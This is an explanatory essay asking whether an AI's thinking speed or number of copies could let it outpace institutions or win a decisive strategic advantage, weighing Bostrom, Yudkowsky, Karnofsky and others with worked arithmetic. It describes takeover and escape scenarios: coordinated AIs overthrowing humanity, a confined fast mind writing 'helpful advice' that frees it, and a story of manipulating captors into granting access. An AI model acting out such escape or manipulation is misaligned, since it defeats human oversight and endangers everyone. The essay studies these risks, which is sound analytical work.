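# Could a fast or numerous AI outpace human institutions, and would speed alone be decisive?

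## What do "fast", "numerous" and "decisive" mean here?

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns the possibility that an AI system, or the people who control one, could take control of the world. Accounts of how this might happen usually assume a machine far wiser than any person. Some writers argue that an AI with roughly human judgement could also prevail if it thought much faster than people do, ran in enough copies, or improved too quickly for anyone to react. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has long stressed the pace of improvement, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has stressed sheer numbers. Critics answer that experiments and factories do not run faster just because a computer does, that rival developers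 are rarely far behind, and that nuclear-armed states are hard to subdue.

The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "fast" can describe how quickly an AI thinks or how quickly it improves. Another reason is that a thousand AIs working for a day look much the same on paper as one AI working for a thousand days.

### Thinking speed, copy count and the pace of improvement

An AI's *speed-up factor* is how many times faster than a person it does the same thinking. At a factor of 50, a report that would take an analyst fifty hours takes the AI one. Its *copy count* is the number of instances running at the same time. Software is easy to copy, so this number is limited mostly by the hardware available to run it. The *pace of improvement* is how much more capable next month's AI is than this month's. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, an AI researcher who ran an online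 reading group on Bostrom's book, compared minds to bakers, who can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. In those terms, the pace of improvement is how quickly the baker gets better in any of these ways.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI for one week, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 person-weeks of work, or about 960 person-years. But no single line of thought in that week is longer than 50 weeks, roughly one year, because a step that depends on the step before it has to wait for it, however many other copies stand ready. The number of steps of thought that can follow one another in a given time is the *serial depth*. With *N* copies, a speed-up factor of *s* and a period of *t*, the work done is *N* × *s* × *t*, while the serial depth is only *s* × *t*. Extra copies do not increase it.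 Very different arrangements can therefore produce the same headline number:

| Copies | Speed-up factor | Work done in a week | Longest chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | about 960 person-years | about 1 year |
| 50,000 | 1 | about 960 person-years | 1 week |
| 1 | 50,000 | about 960 person-years | about 960 years |

Which arrangement is best depends on the task. Checking a million documents for forgeries splits neatly among copies. A long mathematical argument may not. If a project contains ten years of steps that each depend on the last, an AI at 50 times human speed needs about ten weeks for it, and adding copies will not shorten that. Grace's own example is looking up a fact on the internet: a person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Groups also pay a price for communicating.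 So the figure of 960 person-years is a ceiling, which the copies reach only if the work divides perfectly and nobody waits for anything. (It also ignores sleep. Set against a person's forty-hour working week, a machine that runs day and night would get through about four times as much, and its longest chain of thought would grow in the same proportion.)

Neither formula includes the pace of improvement. An AI could think at 50 times human speed for a decade without getting any better, and another could think at human speed while its developers replaced it every month with a much more capable one. Evidence that AI models improve quickly from year to year therefore doesn't show that one of them could out-think a government in an afternoon.

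Bostrom uses *takeoff* for the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and he classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days (elsewhere in the book he includes weeks), a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, instead measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His milestones require enough copies to replace every person doing those tasks, whereas Bostrom's measure tracks the most capable single system. The same takeoff could therefore be fast by Bostrom's measure and slower by Davidson's if a shortage of chips still limited the number of copies after the most capable system had far surpassed human ability.

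### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude, so the copies in the example above, at a factor of 50, would fall short. A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any thinking system that exists now. Bostrom notes that increasing the world's population by half would not be enough to produce one. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. He compares the difference to the one between people and chimpanzees or dolphins.

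An AI that is "no wiser than people" could be a speed or a collective superintelligence but not a quality one. This restriction keeps the question interesting, since few doubt that a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees would be dangerous. But the restriction is not stable. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the others, and could do so sooner than people could from today's starting point. A very fast mind of merely human quality might use its speed to design a better mind. If it wins that way, its success is at least partly due to the pace of improvement and does not show that speed alone is decisive.

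### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as advantages in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination".

The term names an ability, which its holder might never use. Bostrom illustrates this with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had, or been within reach of, a decisive military advantage. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to hand control of nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused. Had the United States used its monopoly to impose its will everywhere, the result would have been what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making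 agency at the highest level. The United States may never have had that ability. In the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of vast territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities.

The difference between having the ability and using it matters in practice because other states may react to the ability alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI let it do so. They worry that a rival who fears such an advantage may attack before it arrives. Reassurance is difficult because a state that secretly meant to exploit its lead would make the same promises and keep them until it was strong enough to break them. Patell and Guest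 also doubt that such an advantage will prove technically possible. A holder could also use the advantage for less than outright rule. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a holder that shuts down every other AI programme by force.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponents. A single modern armoured division would have been decisive in the year 1000 but would not be today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs, and members of Grace's reading group had argued over the same comparison years earlier. One argued that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered an empire, twice. Others replied that much of their success was due to smallpox and large numbers of local allies. Either way, the same few hundred men would not have conquered any country in Europe, where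 their weapons and diseases were ordinary.

Whether an AI's advantage is decisive depends on how well others can resist it, so the lead it needs could be small or large. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that the test is whether an AI's ability to attack in some particular field exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself there. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge could be enough, even without greatly superior general intelligence. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) observes that even a superintelligent AI might lack a decisive advantage if others only slightly less capable could resist it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter definition, which requires "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents".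 This definition usefully takes the opponents' responses into account, but most historical conquerors would not have met it.

The advantage depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals, which can be measured in time or in discoveries. A *clock-time lead* is how long a rival needs to reach the point where the leader is now. An *ideas lead* is how many useful discoveries the leader has that its rivals lack. The same clock-time lead can correspond to different ideas leads. Six months may mean three discoveries in one period and thirty in a later one, if research has become ten times as productive in between.

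### Who might hold it

The holder could be an AI acting for itself, a company or a state, and each faces different obstacles. A state has an army and territory, while a company, however capable its AI, operates inside a state that can inspect it, nationalise it or close it down. Grace similarly argued that the United States might conceivably have dominated the world with the atomic bomb in 1945, but that any small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

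In practice, it may be hard to separate companies from the state. Private firms are building the most capable systems, but Patell and Guest write mainly about the American government because it can buy what the firms make. They cite military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the firms and the state at all. Patell and Guest quote evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind laboratory as an extension of American state power.

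An AI acting for itself could also hold a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a government that builds one to gain a decisive advantage may find that the advantage belongs to the AI. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the case where one AI agent could take over if it tried from the case where several could do so by coordinating. In a third case, many AIs seek power independently, perhaps even against each other, and people lose control through the combined effect. Carlsmith thinks the world could avoid the single-agent case by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist. He finds the coordinated case harder to rule out, because the obvious defence against one powerful AI is to rely on other powerful AIs.

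It is not always clear whether copies of the same system count as one AI or many. A thousand identical instances that reliably pursue one goal behave, for strategic purposes, like a single agent. If their goals or instructions diverge, they are closer to Carlsmith's coalition and have the usual problems of holding together.

### Weaker thresholds

World domination is a demanding standard, and some writers think it diverts attention from dangers that arrive earlier. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a lower threshold, a *major strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here is serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked both civilisation and itself would cause such a catastrophe without ever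 holding a decisive advantage. Sotala adds that an AI might act before it was sure of winning if it expected a rival AI to move first, since waiting may only worsen its chances. However, anyone who can order the launch of a large nuclear arsenal already meets the lower threshold without AI, so we can infer little from an AI reaching it about whether speed or numbers made the difference.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, focuses on when it becomes too late to act rather than on how much power an AI has. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines the *point of no return* as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI governs anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems that don't think especially fast spread through the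 economy and make so much money that politicians can no longer bring themselves to slow things down.

Whether a point of no return has passed depends on which remedies are considered. It may be too late for a new law but not for an emergency order. *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) discusses a "soft" version, in which governments could still switch the AI systems off in theory but no longer have the political will. A commentator there objects that political will comes and goes, so governments may pass a soft point of no return and later regain the will to act.

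### When is an institution too slow?

An institution's *response time* is how long it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. AI outpaces an institution when that response time is longer than the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the point after which nobody can reverse the harm. Suppose a regulator needs 180 days to respond: 30 to notice a problem, 60 to agree on a remedy and 90 to put it into effect. The regulator is too slow if the harm becomes irreversible 120 days after the first sign, but has time to spare if that takes a year, even if the AI thinks a million times faster than any official.

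The test applies to any harm, not only to a takeover. A government might be too slow to prevent a disaster even if no one gains control as a result. It might also have ample time and do nothing, in which case speed did not cause the failure.

Carlsmith's case of uncoordinated AIs shows why the window for responding matters. If a second AI escapes human control a few days after the first, people may face both at once. If it escapes six months later, they may have already dealt with the first, even though the AIs are as clever and quick as in the other version.

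Preparation can shorten response time. Grace remarks that organisations tend to be slower than the people in them, yet a large shop can react to a shoplifter as quickly as one person can, because an employee is already there with instructions worked out months or years before. In Bostrom's classification, a moderate takeoff leaves time to apply existing laws and systems but not to build new ones, while in a fast takeoff almost everything depends on preparations already in place. The alternative is to gain more time to respond through *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows so that safeguards can catch up.

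If there is no visible sign until the harm is irreversible, institutions have no time to prevent it, and even one that could act within the hour would be too late. Secrecy can therefore give an AI the advantage that people tend to attribute to speed.

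## Would thinking faster be enough to win?

If a mind like ours can run on electronics at all, it might think much faster than it does on neurons, because the hardware is faster. Bostrom notes in the book's chapter on forms of superintelligence that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor completes about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

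Yudkowsky (2007), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that physics would permit a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one without being any smaller or colder. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would live through a subjective year in a little over 31 seconds of outside time, and through a thousand years in under nine hours. The effect is already large at much lower factors:

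| Speed-up factor | Outside time for one subjective year | What a ten-minute meeting feels like | What an outside day feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 100 minutes | 10 days |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 17 hours | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 69 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 19 years | 2,700 years |

At the higher factors, human opponents would seem almost frozen. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed. Before the cup reached the carpet, the mind could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (Bostrom gives the fall several hours. A drop of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which at that factor is about an hour and a quarter, so the nap would have to be short.)

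The last step of the argument concerns strategy. Suppose ministers meet for ten minutes to decide how to deal with an AI running at 10,000 times their speed. The AI has 69 subjective days to work through the decisions they might reach and prepare an answer to each. When they announce one, it can drop the plans that no longer fit and make new ones before anyone leaves the room, so it replans many times for each time they act and never has to improvise.

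But 69 days of thinking does not give the AI 69 days of news. If it cannot tell which of two policies the ministers favour, more thinking may not help it find out. Speed helps most when the AI already has the relevant facts or can produce new ones by computing, as when it searches software for flaws.

A single fast mind would also do much less thinking in total than humanity does. At a million times human speed, it would do as much as a million people, and there are more than eight billion. Its advantage is serial depth, because it could follow a line of argument for the equivalent of a thousand years in less than a day. Grace suggests in *Superintelligence 5* that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well. However, a million-fold mind is not comparable to all of humanity, so this doesn't tell us which would win.

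### What each author claims for speed

The boldest early claim for speed alone came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who argued that a much faster mind could escape human confinement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. He called a mind that is human in quality but much faster "weak superhumanity".

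Such a prisoner would have plenty of time to compose the advice but little chance to see how the masters received it. Three years of the prisoner's time are about 95 seconds of theirs, long enough to read perhaps a page. If they then took a week to act on it, the prisoner would wait about 19,000 years for the result. Software could pause while it waited, but pausing would bring no extra feedback, so the advice would have to work more or less at the first attempt. Vinge's example is still a good reason to distrust confinement, since one mistake by a careless jailer is enough for an escape, but it doesn't show that the escaped mind would go on to control anything.

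Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter addresses an objection to Vinge's fast mind, which is that a mind dependent on human hands can change the world only as fast as those hands move. Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would put all its ingenuity into finding the shortest route to a faster way to act on the world, most plausibly machines that manipulate individual molecules. Once it had those machines, he argues, people would lose because events would unfold on its timescale instead of theirs. Winning this way requires a scientific breakthrough and a new kind of machinery as well as fast thought, and how quickly anyone could build that machinery depends more on laboratory work than on thought. The chapter also gives at least as much weight to AI that improves itself, and to differences in the quality of minds as large as those between species, as it does to speed.

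Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is the most vivid version of the argument, and readers could easily take it for a story about speed alone. Humanity takes the AI's usual role as the fast mind in the box. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. The first instalment contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. In the ten years before the next one, the world's physicists and cryptographers work out the physics of the universe that sent it. Over the following millennia, people realise that they are living in a simulation and that its makers are not very intelligent. They learn the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, solve their equivalent of the protein-folding problem and trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines,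 which build better ones. The operation takes three alien days from the first conversation, or half a billion human years.

The speed-up factor in the story is therefore about 60 billion, sixty thousand times the figure in Yudkowsky's chapter. The humans are also far cleverer than the aliens, whose Einsteins might be only as clever as our undergraduates. They are cleverer than real people too, with an average IQ of 140 on our scale and a potential Einstein in every thousand. Yudkowsky says explicitly that they were smarter as well as faster. Partway through, he draws the moral that even Einstein came nowhere near extracting all that could be learned from the available evidence, which isn't a point about speed. The story makes it easier to imagine how a contest might feel from the losing side, but it can't show what speed would achieve without superior intelligence, because its humans have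 both.

In his chapter, Bostrom compares the tasks that suit different kinds of mind, but he doesn't claim that speed would be enough to take over the world. All else being equal, a speed superintelligence would excel at tasks that need a long series of steps in strict order. Bostrom expects it to prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds, because the physical world would seem so slow. At a million-fold speed-up, even a message to the other side of the globe would seem to take about as long as a jet flight does for a passenger today, so fast minds that needed to talk often might have to share a building.

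Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI strongly superior to humans on only one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage". Speed could be one of those dimensions, so this is the closest any of these authors comes to saying that speed alone would be enough, though they say only that it may be. Their evidence is that groups of people have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. But those groups had better weapons and knowledge, and did not think faster than the people they conquered.

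The book also includes a fictional story about an AI takeover. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the story that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. They say this with much more confidence, but the AI they describe can also copy itself almost at once, coordinate the copies towards one goal and work around the clock, so it would win through speed and numbers together.

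### Vinge's sped-up dog

Vinge made the best-known objection to relying on speed. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed," he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because more time wouldn't enable a dog to understand something like calculus. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly assumed a mind that was merely faster than ours, and that the future was better understood by considering "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from ours.

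The obvious reply is that people are not dogs. A person can read, write down results, notice a mistake in an old proof and invent a better notation. The human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago, yet in that time people have gone from stone tools to nuclear reactors. More thinking time does give minds of our quality new abilities, provided that they can store and build on what they learn. (This evidence comes from whole populations who traded, argued and ran experiments, and one mind thinking alone might get much less from the same number of years.)

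People can do AI research, so a fast mind of human quality might design a better mind, which a dog could not do with any amount of time. Vinge allowed in an aside that the result might be different if someone first rewired the dog's mind cleverly and then ran it at high speed. A human-level AI could try to rewire its own mind. Suppose that finding a better design takes ten years of pure thought. At 10,000 times human speed, that would take less than nine hours. If the work also needs ten training runs of a month each, one after another, it would still take ten months, so the size of the gain depends on how much of the research is thinking.

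Bostrom distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, which is what it can accomplish as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which also includes what it could accomplish by first building something better. The dog objection is about direct reach. On direct reach, Bostrom partly agrees with Vinge, calling quality superintelligence "in some vague sense" the most capable form because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. Such problems would have many interlocking parts, where nobody can check one step separately from the rest, and solving them may need concepts that no human mind can form or use. Bostrom suggests some kinds of strategy as a possible example, which matters if the contest is for control of the world. But he also allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some problems that a loosely organised crowd could not.

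Each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things. Bostrom adds that present-day humans could too, if we can eventually build a superintelligence of any form. In this respect, a fast mind's only advantage over us is that it could achieve those things sooner.

The case for speed also depends on a mind that can make good use of a very long life. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time. At a million-fold speed-up, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. In the version of the essay that appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he added that a mind which stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. Operators could restore the software from an earlier copy or pass its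 notes to a fresh one. But a fresh copy would have to read the notes, and somebody or something would have to judge which of 57,000 years of ideas were worth keeping. At a hundred-fold speed-up this hardly matters, because three weeks would be less than six subjective years.

### How fast do current systems think?

None of this measures how fast an actual AI thinks. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what might be physically possible on existing hardware. They start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. Then they suppose that imitating one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand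 further sequential steps.

The researcher Ege Erdil rejects this style of reasoning in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when Nvidia's H100 was the latest AI chip. A graphics processor's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but nothing useful happens in one tick. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A large matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a language model, has to run for about 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications, which have to run one after another. Each *token*, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step, therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. At that rate the model produces 50 tokens a second, and each takes about 20 million clock ticks.

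Erdil then estimated how fast a model could run with as much computation as a brain. By common estimates, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about as many as an H100. Models at the time needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so with that much computation they could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the AI of that time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although it was much better at doing many things at once.

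The two sides are partly answering different questions. Erdil described how people then ran language models, while Yudkowsky and Soares asked what someone could build. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own circuit. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take about 310,000 times the silicon of a single H100, and the engineer expected it to run one to two million times faster than the brain. Erdil called the idea speculative and pointed out that the clock of a chip kilometres across would be limited to about 300,000 ticks a second, because signals can't travel faster than light. The engineer replied that the designers would split the work among thousands of small chips. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a review of how faster computing affects the economy and risk, supports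 the more general point that today's computing is far from its physical limits on speed.

We can also compare how fast people and machines produce output. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a study of why human behaviour carries only about ten bits of information a second. Slow fingers are only part of the explanation, because people also take in information slowly. In one record-breaking blindfolded solution of a Rubik's cube, the competitor spent about 5.5 of the 12.78 seconds studying the cube. Identifying one of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the competitor took in roughly 12 bits a second.

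Commenters under Erdil's post estimated that 50 tokens a second is about 20 words a second, ten times as fast as the fast typist and about five times as fast as most adults read. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of smarter-than-human AI, claims that current systems already produce prose, art and code "orders of magnitude" faster than any human can. For prose at 50 tokens a second, this was an exaggeration, since 20 times the speed of someone typing one word a second is little more than one order of magnitude faster. It is less of an exaggeration now that specialised chips, such as those made by Cerebras, can run some large models at more than 1,000 tokens a second, which by the same conversion is 200 times the speed of the fast typist.

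But output rate alone doesn't determine how much faster an AI solves a problem than a person does, because the AI may need many more words. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a problem takes an engineer two hours, and a model running at 50 tokens a second writes 100,000 tokens before it solves it. The model takes 33 minutes, so it is 3.6 times as fast. If it tries several approaches that fail and writes a million tokens, it takes five and a half hours and is slower than the engineer. Waiting for programs to run and correcting mistakes would reduce any advantage further. A smaller model with fewer layers would produce each token sooner, but it would probably make more mistakes.

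Elapsed time on a whole task is a better measure, provided the person and the AI work to the same standard. Even then, the result applies only to that task and that hardware. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary machines needed orders of magnitude more time than the best players to match them. Their speed-up factor was therefore well below one, even though computers would soon dominate the game.

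The length of the tasks an AI can do also doesn't show how fast it works. Evaluators often describe a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because this is a convenient measure of difficulty. An AI that succeeds at eight-hour tasks might finish one in ten minutes or in two days. Similarly, a team of AI agents that completes a large project quickly may have saved most of the time by dividing the work, so the project's duration doesn't show how fast any one agent thinks.

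If an AI were as much as 100 times faster than a person across a whole task, it would live through a subjective year in less than four days and have 17 hours to think during a ten-minute meeting. That would help greatly in a negotiation or a cyberattack, but its opponents could still sleep on a decision and reply before the AI had lived through two months. Much higher speeds may be possible, but they would be expensive. The engineer who proposed the million-fold design did not expect anyone to build it, because the same chips and electricity would earn more running slower systems shared by many users. As long as that is true, most new hardware will go into running more copies.

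## Could many AIs of human ability overpower humanity by numbers?

Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that enough AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity, even if none of them was smarter or faster than a capable person. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and asks readers to assume that AIs around the world coordinate to overthrow us. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

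AIs could become numerous because running an AI costs much less than developing it. Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows, but running it on one more computer costs almost nothing. Similarly, a company that had just trained the first human-level AI would still have its training computers and could run copies on them.

### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with biology. He supposed that such an AI arrives in about 2036, that training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computation that went into training could therefore run a single copy for

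10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 317 million years.

It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion (65% of 7.9 billion), so the copies would equal about 6% of it (he gives a range of 5–10%). They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one.

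If training took a year, the machines used to train the AI could run 317 million copies of it at once. If training took three months, the machines would have to be four times as powerful, and could run nearly 1.3 billion.

With 317 million copies, people of working age would still outnumber the AIs by 16 to one. But because the copies would not rest, they could do about a quarter as much work as all the world's working-age people. The rest of the argument depends on the number of copies growing. Karnofsky expects each copy to have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. So even this argument from numbers needs some improvement in the technology,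 if only to make each AI cheaper to run.

### Checking the inputs

The result is very sensitive to the two inputs. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times her central estimate of the computation available for it in 2036. He adds that her central assumptions, taken together, would give an even larger population, and that a later arrival date would too. The reverse also holds. If developers reach human-level AI sooner, with a much smaller training run, the same computers can run far fewer copies:

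| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year | Share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million | 6% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.2 million | 0.06% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 32,000 | 0.0006% |

At 2021 prices, about a dollar for 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the training run in Karnofsky's example would have cost $10 trillion.

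The leading developers don't usually publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders cannot put 2026 figures into the formula. A commenter on the essay suggested another check. For the cost of training a language model, a developer can produce roughly as much text as the model learned from, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose the model learned from 30 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the training budget would pay for about 19,000 copies for a year, or 190,000 at the high end. The commenter expected this number to level off as developers ran out of text, while the models kept improving. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and generates much of its own training material, could raise the number of copies again. But for the budget to cover several hundred million copies, training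 would have to cost far more relative to running a copy than this rule implies.

We can also estimate how many copies could run from what customers pay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a copy writing 50 tokens a second all year would cost about $63,000, plus a charge for what it read. A million copies would cost about $63 billion, which a large state or one of the richest companies could pay. Three hundred million would cost about $19 trillion, more than half of annual US economic output. A developer running its own model would pay less than its customers, and computing will probably be much cheaper by 2036. Even so, at 2026 prices, a hostile or obedient workforce of millions is far more plausible than one of hundreds of millions.

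The same price list includes an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token, so a customer who chooses it gets half as much text for the same money.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes fewer but faster copies. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, and three million at a hundred times would match Karnofsky's 300 million. Although that total is the same, each of Amodei's instances could follow a line of thought 100 times as long in the same period.

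Amodei asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million AIs. He says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but assumes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Even at that rate, the country would do as much thinking as 500 million ordinary people. He concludes that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His example doesn't show that numbers alone would be enough, because each AI is also more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Karnofsky assumes AIs no better than well-paid professionals, so his argument depends on having many more of them or on much faster growth.

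### Do extra copies keep adding useful work?

Suppose 5% of a project consists of steps that have to be done one after another. Ten copies would finish it about 7 times as fast as one copy, 100 copies about 17 times, 1,000 copies 19.6 times, and a million copies 20 times. By Amdahl's law, *N* copies speed up a job by a factor of 1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ *N*), where *q* is the share of the work that can't be split among them. As *N* grows, the factor approaches 1 ÷ *q*.

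FormaTheoria, a Chinese project, uses AI agents to translate published mathematics into code in which a computer can check every step, a process known as formalisation. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that between January and August 2026 the project formalised four major theorems about groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Agents worked on independent tasks at the same time, but made any change that might affect the whole project one at a time. The project measured this as 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. The finished network contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458 levels. If each statement took equally long and agents had to wait for every result they relied on, even unlimited copies could work at most about 66 times as fast as one (30,298 ÷ 458).

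Good planning can avoid some of this waiting. Formalisation software lets an agent state a result, use it in later arguments and leave its proof to another agent, so work on level 400 can begin on the first day. But someone has to know in advance what the 400 levels are, which is much easier for a theorem that people have already proved than for original research.

The start-up Axiom Math had such a plan when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, includes the blueprint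 the agents received at the start. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

Dozens of agents were therefore enough to do in less than a month what would have taken people many years. But they had a detailed plan, a program that could check every step, and plenty of human help. The website lists 31 human contributors, so there may have been almost as many people as agents. The formal proof also had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious departure required a new theorem, which Huxiu reports the team proved with two specialists in the field.

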